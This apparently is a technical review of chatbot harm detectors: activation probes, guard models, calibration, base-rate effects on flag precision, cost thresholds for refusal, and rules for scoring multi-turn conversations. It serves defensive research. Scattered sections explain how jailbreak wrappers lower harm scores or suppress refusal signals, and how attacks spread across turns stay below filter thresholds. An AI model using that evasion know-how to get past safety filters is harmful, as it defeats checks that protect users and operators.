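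Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one dataset and tested it on eight, including WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts. They report F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged over the harmful and benign classes, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Detector | Average F1 on eight test sets | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD in OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| HERALD in Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
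| HERALD in Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| HERALD in Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| Last layer's projection only, in OLMo2-7B | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| Best guard model in each column | 87.8 | 96.9 |

The paper's figures show HERALD beating all four guard models on WildJailbreak only when it runs in OLMo2-7B, though the paper claims this result for all four chatbots. The paper also labels the guard models A to D without naming them, so nobody else can check the comparison. On average, HERALD beat the two other activation-based detectors in all four chatbots. It takes almost no computation to run, so a result close to a good guard model's is still useful.

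The shape of the path contributes less than the paper's framing suggests. In OLMo2-7B, it adds 1.5 points to the average and 2.1 points on WildJailbreak, compared with the last projection alone. Replacing the learned directions with random ones still gave an average of 79.9. Harmful and benign test prompts probably differ so much in topic and style that almost any projection picks up some of the difference. HERALD was weakest on real user queries from ToxicChat (74.6, against 78.9 for the best guard model) and on OpenAI's moderation dataset (73.1 against 81.5). Mohammad and Bayazıt suspect that these two datasets contain more harm that is implicit or depends on context.

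The steady rise may also be specific to this way of measuring. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) detects jailbreaks from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are. It reports that the signal is concentrated in the middle layers and gets worse at the last one.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

Chatbots refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two groups might be detecting that the model is about to refuse rather than that the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated this in three chatbots by looking at harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused.

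At the last token of the user's message, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled those of other harmful requests. After the formatting tokens that software adds between the message and the answer, they resembled those of other answered requests. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. This suggests that harmfulness is easiest to read at the end of the message and refusal just before the answer.

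Zhao and colleagues then extracted a direction from each place and added it to the hidden states of harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. To test whether the two directions do the same thing, the team appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No", which is normal for a harmless request, to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction seems to make the model decline without changing how it classifies the request.

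The same paper turns the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares a prompt's hidden states with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and assigns the prompt to the closer group. For harmless requests that the chatbots had wrongly refused, Latent Guard was right in 78.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the chatbot, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 was right in 50% to 84.4%. An operator could use such a signal to reduce over-refusal. Latent Guard also caught 41.6% to 75% of successful jailbreaks that used persuasive rephrasing, compared with at most 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. In Qwen2, however, it caught only 53.5% of template-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

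In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. They also examined three jailbreak methods. While the model read the prompt, one method suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and a third suppressed both. Once the model began writing its harmful answer, the harmfulness signal was strong under the first two methods and returned more weakly under the third. A probe on the answer could therefore catch some attacks that a probe on the prompt misses.

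Role-play wrappers seem to act mainly on refusal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired harmful requests with benign ones on the same topic and put both into the same wrappers. In the successful attacks, the difference between the harmful and benign hidden states remained strong at the request but shrank where the answer begins. Reversing selected changes caused by the role-play made the models refuse again, which is good evidence that those changes helped cause the compliance.

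These findings suggest that a harm score would still catch a jailbreak whose wrapper weakens only refusal. But if the wrapper also weakens the harmfulness signal, the attacks most likely to work may get the lowest harm scores.

### Do harm scores predict which jailbreaks succeed?

Luo and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. They used a plain and a wrapped version of each request, which gave 400 prompts, and spread five types of wrapper evenly over the harmful and benign requests. They ran every prompt on their main target model, Llama-3.1-8B, and used Llama Guard 3 to classify its answers as harmful or not.

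Their harm score comes from attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on one token when it processes another. Detectors of this kind usually read the weights at positions that depend on the prompt, so adding a wrapper also changes where they are measured. To avoid this, the team inserted three artificial tokens at a fixed position before the user's message and measured how much the final token drew on them. A set of decision trees, trained on 2,000 prompts from another dataset, converted the measurements to a score. The team removed the artificial tokens before generating the answers.

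| | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| AUROC for harmful against benign requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the requests more dangerous and harder to recognise as harmful from their scores. Based on the effects Luo and colleagues report, wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign ones by about 0.03.

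The last row of the table compares harmful requests only with each other. Of the 100 wrapped requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed, which gives 27 × 73 = 1,971 pairs of a success and a failure. An AUROC of 0.220 means that the successful attack scored higher in only about 22% of these pairs. The ranking is still informative, because reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.78. However, an operator couldn't simply block low-scoring prompts, because benign prompts have low scores too.

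Part of the reversal arises because some types of wrapper both succeeded more often and got lower scores. After the team adjusted for this, the AUROC rose to 0.333, still clearly below 0.5. Four other ways of reading a harm score from the model's internals gave values between 0.145 and 0.248, so the inserted tokens don't explain the reversal. When Llama Guard 3 scored the prompts instead of the answers, it recognised harmful requests well, but its AUROC for success was 0.507, about the same as guessing.

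Luo and colleagues suggest that a wrapper may weaken the features the harm score relies on and separately change whether the model complies. This fits the internal signals that Chua and colleagues measured, but the audit doesn't prove it.

### What the reversal does to a filter

The team set a threshold using only benign prompts, aiming to flag 5% of them. The threshold flagged 5.7% of other benign prompts from the same source. The team also tried a target of 10%.

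| Wrapped harmful requests blocked | Target of 5% false positives | Target of 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 73 failed attacks | 31 (42.5%) | 59 (80.8%) |
| Of the 27 successful attacks | 4 (14.8%) | 8 (29.6%) |

The failed attacks tended to score higher than the successful ones, so most of the requests that the filter blocked were ones that Llama would have refused or answered harmlessly anyway. At the 5% target, the team attributes 24% of the successful attacks that the filter missed to this reversed ranking, 53% to prompts that it would have missed even without a wrapper, and 23% to the general drop in scores after wrapping.

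The filter still helped, reducing the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. Blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random would stop only 1 or 2 of the 27 on average, so the filter stopped about 2.6 times as many while blocking the same share of benign prompts. Blocking 35 of the 100 attacks at random would have stopped more of the successful ones than the filter did, but random blocking at that rate would also block 35% of benign prompts.

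The share of harmful answers among the admitted requests rose from 27% to 35%, because the filter had mostly removed attacks that would have failed. It did 8.4 percentage points worse than blocking the same share of requests at random. However, every request in this group was an attack, and the gap shrank to 0.7 points when the team added an equal number of wrapped benign requests.

A classifier can use the same internal measurements to predict whether an attack will succeed, if it is trained on examples labeled by success. Luo and colleagues trained one on whether Llama had produced a harmful answer and tested it on requests it hadn't seen. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests and 0.875 on types of wrapper missing from its training data. When it blocked the same share of attacks as the filter, only about 6% of the attacks it admitted led to a harmful answer. On WildJailbreak,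 whose prompts don't follow fixed templates, its AUROC fell to 0.725. These AUROCs measure how well the classifier separates harmful requests that succeed from those that fail, so they don't show how many benign users it would block.

### How far the audit carries

The central result is based on 27 successes in one model, as labeled by automatic judges. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, labeled only 14 of the 27 as successes, but the harm score's AUROC remained 0.220 with its labels. The team also randomly sampled five more Llama responses to each request, and the AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252 under three definitions of success.

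The reversal didn't appear for Mistral, where the Llama-based score ranked successes at about chance (AUROC 0.491). Mistral gave harmful answers to 68% of the plain harmful requests, so the wrappers had little room to raise that rate. For Qwen the AUROC was 0.163, but there were only 10 successes. The team also tried seven published attack methods on Llama and found a combined AUROC of 0.313. The results for several individual methods were too uncertain to distinguish from chance, but the score wasn't clearly better than chance at predicting success for any of the seven.

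Testing a harm score on its original task can also be misleading. When the team put only the harmful prompts into a simple text encoding, the AUROC for recognising them was between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded the benign prompts as well, it dropped to about 0.5. The higher AUROC came from detecting the encoding, which a much simpler program could also do.

In the audit, "harmful intent" is again a label on the request. Safety researchers sent all 200 requests with that label, so none were sent with harmful intent in the ordinary sense. The audit shows that a score for harmful requests can fail to predict harmful answers, but it can't measure how well the score identifies malicious people, because the experiment didn't include any.

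### ProbGuard and the risk of the coming answer

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, train a guard model to predict the outcome from the start. Their target is the probability that an answer which has just begun will turn out unsafe. To estimate it, they let the chatbot write the first few tokens, then have it finish the answer 16 times with random sampling. A judge model labels each full answer as safe (0) or unsafe (1), and the average is the training target:

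C = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J₁₆) / 16

If 12 of the 16 answers are unsafe, the target is 0.75. ProbGuard learns to predict this number without generating the 16 answers. Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate, but they led to the same safe-or-unsafe decision as 128 samples in 96.4% of cases.

ProbGuard reads token probabilities instead of hidden states. Along with the prompt, it receives the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step of the answer so far, including those the chatbot didn't choose. These can reveal, for example, that a chatbot was close to refusing even though its answer started politely. Using probabilities also lets ProbGuard work with different chatbots, while a probe on hidden states only works with the model it was trained for.

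The team compared predictions with the sampled risk using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between them. For Qwen3-8B on one of three datasets, ProbGuard scored 0.014 after ten tokens, and the best of 13 alternatives scored 0.115. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.12 and 0.34. But the comparison favours ProbGuard because the team trained it to predict the sampled risk, while most of the alternatives classify text as safe or unsafe.

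The team also used ProbGuard to stop answers after ten tokens. Across six jailbreak methods on the AdvBench dataset, this cut the average success rate against Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 0.8%, compared with 3.7% for Llama Guard 3. On HarmBench, the rate fell from 37.8% to 0.7%, matching the best alternative. The main results don't include a false positive rate for ordinary requests, so it's unclear how many harmless answers ProbGuard would cut off.

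ProbGuard's score has a clearer meaning than most harm scores because anyone can check it by sampling more answers. ProbGuard works only after the chatbot starts writing, so it can't replace a filter that blocks prompts before then.

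## Thresholds, base rates and the limit set by identical prompts

Huang and colleagues could check ProbGuard's predictions by sampling more answers. With an ordinary harm score, researchers can only compare the score with annotators' labels. If a guard model gives 100 prompts a score of 0.7 each and annotators have marked 70 of them as harmful, the score is well calibrated, because its probability matches how often the event occurs. But the event here is an annotator marking a prompt as harmful, and the number of senders who meant harm could be 70, 3 or none.

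### Calibration to labels

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It uses a guard's confidence, which is the probability the guard assigns to its own verdict, so a harm score of 0.1 counts as a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.9. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and add up the following over all bins:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |acc − conf|

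Here N is the total number of verdicts, n is the number in the bin, acc is the share of the bin's verdicts that match the labels, and conf is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 54 match the labels, and 40 with a confidence of 0.70, of which 20 match. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

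That value is ordinary for current guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen of them, including the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table gives the average ECE for five of the guards and their results on two of the datasets. BeaverTails contains prompts with answers, and PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

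| Guard model | Average ECE | BeaverTails | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 0.088 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.095 | 0.266 | 0.075 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.109 | 0.127 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.235 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 0.258 | 0.176 | 0.654 |

Of these five guards, Llama Guard 3 is the best calibrated on PHTest and the worst calibrated on BeaverTails. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard's reported ECE will hold on the operator's own traffic.

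A model's measured calibration error also depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. Most real traffic is benign, so an operator using this model would probably see an error much closer to 0.730 than to 0.368.

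Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. In temperature scaling, developers convert each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), divide the logit by a constant T chosen using labelled examples, and convert the result back to a score. Hu found that the best T for the six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, which would turn a score of 0.99 into 0.85 or 0.62. Scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. However, the ranking stays the same and scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still flags the same prompts.

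A low ECE doesn't guarantee a good filter either. On a set that is half harmful, a program that scores every prompt 0.5 has an ECE of 0 but can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

Lek and colleagues also acknowledge that their guard's probabilities reflect the label noise and policy assumptions in its training data, and that temperature scaling can't remove these effects.

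### Choosing a threshold from benign prompts

Operators can choose a threshold by scoring a sample of benign prompts and deciding what share of them may be flagged, as Luo and colleagues did.

A threshold set on a sample of benign prompts keeps its target false-positive rate only if the sample resembles the traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with those of stored benign and malicious examples. They set the threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming to flag 5% of benign prompts. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the chatbot. With a sample this small, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not 11.6% or more.

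The team then reset the threshold using ToxicChat prompts. The false positive rate returned to roughly 5%, but the detector caught fewer attacks. With Llama-2, average detection across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier success had come from a threshold that real users' prompts would have triggered constantly.

Recall falls even further at stricter false-positive targets. With Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962, but it caught 74.2% of attacks at a target of 5% and only 17.4% at a target of 1%. None of the detectors based on model internals that Tehabsim and colleagues tested averaged more than 41.6% at the 1% target. The AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it also counts thresholds that would block a third or half of all benign prompts.

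Some guards give the operator almost no choice of threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before judging a chatbot's answer. The guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, probably because the written reasoning had already determined the verdict. Suppose such a guard gives 8% of benign answers a score of 1. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then flags about 8% of them, so moving the threshold barely helps an operator who wants 1%. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

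Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing any reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. The study covers one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks, so other reasoning guards may spread their scores more evenly. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) notes that commercial guards often return only a verdict, so the customer has no score to calibrate and no threshold to move.

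### When few senders are malicious

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common malicious requests are, but the share of flags that are right does. If π is the base rate (the share of malicious requests in all traffic), R is recall and F is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, 100 of them from people who mean harm, and a filter flags 90 of those 100. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign prompts. Of its 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, or about 0.9%. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each flag, checking them all would take about 336 hours.

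Catching all 100 malicious prompts would raise the share of flags that are right only to about 1%. Reducing false positives helps far more. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the filter flags about 500 benign prompts, and 15% of its flags are right. For half of its flags to be right, it could flag only 90 benign prompts, or about one in 11,000.

Measured error rates are far from this. Faulkner and colleagues tested three open guard models on thirteen safety and security datasets. The table applies the models' average error rates to the same invented traffic.

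| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Malicious prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter, strict threshold | 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Invented filter, looser threshold | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20B | 51% | 6% | 51 | 59,994 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 54% | 7% | 54 | 69,993 | 0.08% |
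| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 41% | 10% | 41 | 99,990 | 0.04% |

The figures would differ in real traffic, because several of the datasets contain instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, which these guards may not have learned to detect, and ordinary chatbot traffic is probably easier to recognise as benign. The base rate is also a guess. If 1,000 of the million prompts were malicious instead of 100, about 8% of the flags from the filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct. The calculation also applies recall measured on texts labelled harmful to all prompts from malicious people. If some of those prompts look harmless, the filter would catch a smaller share of them.

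A test set with a high share of attacks can hide how many benign prompts a low threshold would flag for each attack it catches. *CT0* (2026) describes a fast classifier tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts from WildJailbreak. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised recall from 88.9% to 95.5% and the false positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%. In the test, the lower threshold caught 132 more harmful prompts and flagged only 20 more benign ones. In the traffic from the example, the same change would catch about 7 more malicious prompts and flag about 95,000 more benign ones.

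Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same effect in records of AI agents' tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in published evaluations of such detectors. One of the team's detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

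The share of correct alerts also depended on the type of benign session. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts were correct if all the other sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% were correct if they all resembled attacks but were harmless. A prompt filter for a security company would probably have the same problem, because the company's legitimate users ask questions that resemble an attacker's.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. Another of the team's detectors flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. Across one million prompts, that rate would produce about 4,000 false flags.

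Some scores have a base rate built in. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and has a language model fill them in twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. If the original words are nine times as probable under the "unsafe" assumption, the score is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. This conversion assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. If only one in 100 is, the odds that this text is unsafe are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of about 8%. An operator could correct the score for any base rate, but Lek and colleagues point out that the real base rate is often unknown.

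### The limit for identical prompts

Better training and thresholds can reduce all of these errors, but no scorer of the text can distinguish between users who send identical prompts. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about getting into a locked phone, and 980 of them own or inherited the phone while 20 stole it. A rule that receives only the text can either answer everyone, wrongly helping the 20 thieves, or refuse everyone, wrongly turning away the other 980.

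In general, let p be the share of a text's senders who are malicious. Answering treats a share p of them wrongly, and refusing treats a share 1 − p wrongly. A rule could also refuse at random with probability q, in which case the expected share of errors is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

This error rate is a weighted average of 1 − p and p, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Any rule that sees only the text therefore misjudges, on average, at least that fraction of the text's senders. For example, refusing half of the phone questions at random would be wrong for about 10 thieves and 490 others. The minimum error rate for all traffic is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p over all texts, weighted by how often people send each one.

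A larger model might estimate p more accurately, but it would still give everyone who sends the same prompt the same score. Even a score perfectly calibrated to intent would be 0.02 for every phone question, including those from thieves. As Wybitul notes, making a chatbot harder to jailbreak doesn't help either, because the thief's question needs no jailbreak.

The limit matters in practice even though long prompts are rarely identical. Three paragraphs about a late father's phone may be a text nobody else has ever sent, but p is still the probability that its sender is malicious, given everything the text contains. If honest people write these details more often than thieves do, p falls and the limit falls with it. But a thief can write the same three paragraphs, and the more often thieves do this, the less the details help to tell them from honest people. The limit is therefore lowest when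 malicious users are careless or don't know what the filter looks for.

Many operators send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, which can help when the model has misread the text. In Na's tests, when ResponseGuard handed off the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, down from 17.2%. Those errors were disagreements with labels, however, and a reviewer who sees only the phone question has no more information about its sender than the model had.

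Further information can lower the limit. Suppose the system can ask for proof of ownership, which 970 of the 980 honest people can provide and one of the 20 thieves can fake. If the system answers everyone with proof and refuses everyone else, it wrongly answers one thief and wrongly refuses ten honest people, making 11 errors instead of the previous minimum of 20. But if only 900 of the honest people had proof, the same rule would make 81 errors, and answering everyone would still make the fewest errors.

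### When refusing is worth the cost

Counting errors assumes that all errors are equally bad. Let B be the cost of blocking a benign user and H the cost of helping a malicious one. If a share p of the senders are malicious, refusing costs (1 − p)B per person on average and answering costs pH. Refusing is cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)B

Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + H) > B, so a system should refuse when

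p > B / (B + H)

If helping a thief into a phone is as bad as turning away an owner, the system should refuse when more than 50% of the senders are thieves. If helping a thief is ten times as bad, the cutoff falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Only 2% of the senders are thieves, so the system should answer. For 1,000 senders, answering does 20 × 10B = 200B of harm, where B is the harm of turning away one owner, while refusing does 980B.

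Suppose 1,000 people ask a question whose answer would help someone make a biological weapon. One of them intends to make one, and helping that person is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a researcher. The cutoff is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, and the share of malicious senders is above it, at 0.1%. Refusing everyone does 999B of harm and answering everyone does 10,000B, so refusal is justified although 99.9% of the people who ask are benign. The system should still answer the phone question, even though it has twenty times as many malicious senders.

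The same method works for a partial answer. Suppose each researcher loses only 0.3B by getting general information without the dangerous detail, because most of them can still use it, and giving it to the malicious person does 500B of harm. The total is 999 × 0.3B + 500B, or about 800B, which is less than the loss from refusing everyone.

H should include only the harm that the answer adds. If the malicious person can find the same information in a textbook, H is small even when the topic is frightening. B also varies, since some people can find an answer elsewhere and others have an urgent problem, such as a ransomware attack on their hospital. The rule is very sensitive to these estimates when p is small. With a cutoff of 0.01%, a rate of one malicious sender in 5,000 is above the cutoff and one in 50,000 is below it, and no benchmark built from text labels can measure that rate.

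The best filter also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Hu calculates the average loss per item as (1 − π) times the false positive rate plus πλ times the share of harmful items missed, where π is here the share of items that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 5% of items are harmful and the two errors are equally bad. With the study's error rates, the average loss is 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, so OLMo's is lower even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. A filter that flagged nothing would have a loss of only 0.05. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the losses become 0.36 for OLMo, 0.22 for Qwen and 0.50 for flagging nothing.

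### Withholding an answer and accusing a user

A harm score can help an operator estimate H, because it reflects how dangerous the requested content looks, but it usually gives much weaker evidence about p. The score can still be enough to justify refusing, because the decision depends on p and H together, and a severe possible harm can make up for a very small p.

Accusing someone is different, because the accusation is false if the person meant no harm, however dangerous the topic. The cutoff still depends on how bad each kind of error is, but the errors are different. If wrongly suspending an account is as bad as leaving a malicious user's account open, the cutoff for suspension is 50%. Leaving the account open may do fairly little harm, because the system has already withheld the dangerous answer and a suspension prevents only later attempts.

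In the biological weapon example, refusing the question protects against the one malicious sender and only modestly inconveniences the other 999. Suspending everyone who asked would treat those 999 people as suspects for a question they had good reasons to ask. Suspending everyone flagged by the filter with a 1% false positive rate would be hardly better, since 9,999 of its 10,089 flags fall on people who meant no harm. The system could accurately tell everyone flagged that it doesn't answer questions of this kind, but a warning about attempted misuse would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

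## Adding up the scores of separate turns

An attacker who spreads a request over several messages may keep each message's score below a filter's threshold. An operator who already has a prompt scorer can respond with little extra work by scoring each user message separately and combining the scores s₁, …, sₙ into one score for the conversation. Whether this detects the attack depends on the rule for combining the scores and on whether the separate messages contain any sign of the attacker's purpose.

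### The highest score and the average

The simplest rule uses the highest message score as the score for the whole conversation. It flags a conversation if any message reaches the threshold, as a filter that checks every message already does. With a threshold of 0.7, it would not flag a conversation whose messages each score 0.5, however many there are.

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. GradSafe adds "Sure", the start of a compliant answer, to a prompt and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that start more likely. Harmful prompts tend to call for similar changes, so the score is the cosine similarity between a prompt's changes and the average for known harmful prompts. The team scored windows of one or more user messages and kept the highest score.

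The rule separated 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people from 183 synthetic benign conversations with an AUROC of 0.98, but the AUROC fell to 0.76 when the benign conversations were 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations flagged more than 90% of the real benign ones. The synthetic conversations were on tame subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns. Short conversations have fewer chances to produce a high maximum score, so a test with short benign conversations and long attacks overstates how well the rule works. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) describe an extreme case in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. In their version of the CoSafe dataset, every positive conversation has three user messages and every negative one has a single message, so a program that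 only counts messages gets an AUROC of 1.

An average seems better suited to persistent attackers because every message contributes to it. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, examines a version that gives later messages more weight. Numbering the messages from 0 to n − 1, the weights rise evenly from 1 to 2:

wᵢ = 1 + i/(n − 1)

average = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If every message has the same score s, then s can be taken out of the sum:

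average = s × Σ wᵢ / Σ wᵢ = s

A weighted average of message scores can't exceed the highest score, whatever positive weights the operator chooses. Twenty messages that each score 0.5 have the same average as two. If the scores differ and the highest is s, replacing every score with s can't lower the average, and the new average is s. So if every message scores below the threshold, the weighted average does too.

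Neither the maximum nor a weighted average can exceed the highest score of any single message, but harmless messages can lower only the average. A message that scores 0.9, followed by three that score 0, gives a weighted average of 0.15. Corll tested the average on nine handwritten attacks with a threshold of 0.7. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and were not flagged, although every user message in them had matched a suspicious pattern.

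### The cumulative sum

To get past the ceiling, a rule has to let small scores add up. Statisticians have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect a lasting change in a series of noisy measurements. Applied to harm scores, it starts at C₀ = 0 and after each message becomes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

The constant k is the score an operator expects from an ordinary message. Each message adds its score minus k to the sum, which never drops below zero, so a long harmless opening can't offset high scores later. With k = 0.2, four messages at 0.4 give sums of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and an alarm set at 0.7 goes off at the fourth. If the middle two messages score 0.1 instead, the sums are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.2.

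Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use a cumulative sum in a detector for multi-turn jailbreaks. They convert each turn's risk score to its logit and subtract the average logit from benign conversations, which plays the part of k. To find out what the sum contributes, they removed it:

| | With the cumulative sum | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| Recall | 88.7% | 93.8% |
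| Average warning before the model complies | 1.11 turns | 1.49 turns |

In SafeDream, adding up the scores mainly prevented false alarms, because one odd turn could no longer trigger an alarm by itself. Waiting for more evidence also made the detector slower and made it miss some attacks. SafeDream computes each turn's score from the model's hidden state after the whole conversation so far, so the experiment supports the rule for adding scores but doesn't show that adding scores of isolated messages is useful.

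### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's own formula is for Parapet, an open-source program that inspects requests on their way to a language model. Parapet has to decide in well under a millisecond without running another model, so it scores messages with regular expressions, search patterns that can each match many variants of a phrase. Each category of pattern has a fixed weight: 0.5 for attempts to change the model's role, 0.4 for instructions planted for later use, and 0.3 each for claims of authorisation and attempts to probe the model's limits. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

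The developer chooses these numbers, whereas a trained classifier learns its weights from data. The score is easy to audit because anyone can see which pattern matched, but a message that makes the same request in other words gets a 0.

The conversation's score is

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1)

The peak is the highest score of any message, and the match ratio is the share of messages that match at least one pattern. The last term is 0 if no category matches. The program adds 0.2 if the scores rise strictly over at least the last three messages, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same text, measured by how many three-word sequences neighbouring messages share. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

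Corll works through three conversations with four user messages each. In the first, only the last message matches a pattern, with a weight of 0.3:

0.3 + 0.45 × 1/4 + 0 = 0.4125

The program allows it. In the second, two messages match patterns from different categories and score 0.3 and 0.5:

0.5 + 0.45 × 2/4 + 0.15 = 0.875

In the third, all four messages match the role pattern:

0.5 + 0.45 × 4/4 + 0 = 0.95

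The program blocks both of these. The table compares the formula with the other rules, using k = 0.1 for the cumulative sum.

| Scores of the four messages | Maximum | Weighted average | Cumulative sum | Peak plus accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4125 |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.95 |

Despite its name, the formula accumulates very little, because the match ratio is itself an average. Twenty matching messages out of twenty give 0.95, the same as two out of two. Corll criticises the weighted average because a 20-turn attack scores no higher than one suspicious turn. The new formula only partly fixes this, since it raises the score for consistency but not for length. The cumulative sum does grow with length, and would be 8 after twenty messages at 0.5.

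### What the evaluation measured

Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 benign ones. It flagged 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and 121 of the benign conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. About 82% of the flagged conversations were attacks. That share would fall to about 7% if attacks made up 0.1% of all conversations instead of 5.5%.

Nearly all the benign conversations came from WildChat, and Corll kept only those in which every turn was marked non-toxic. This probably removed many of those hardest to tell from attacks. The remaining false positives included role-play, creative writing with authority figures, and ordinary discussions of what AI systems can do.

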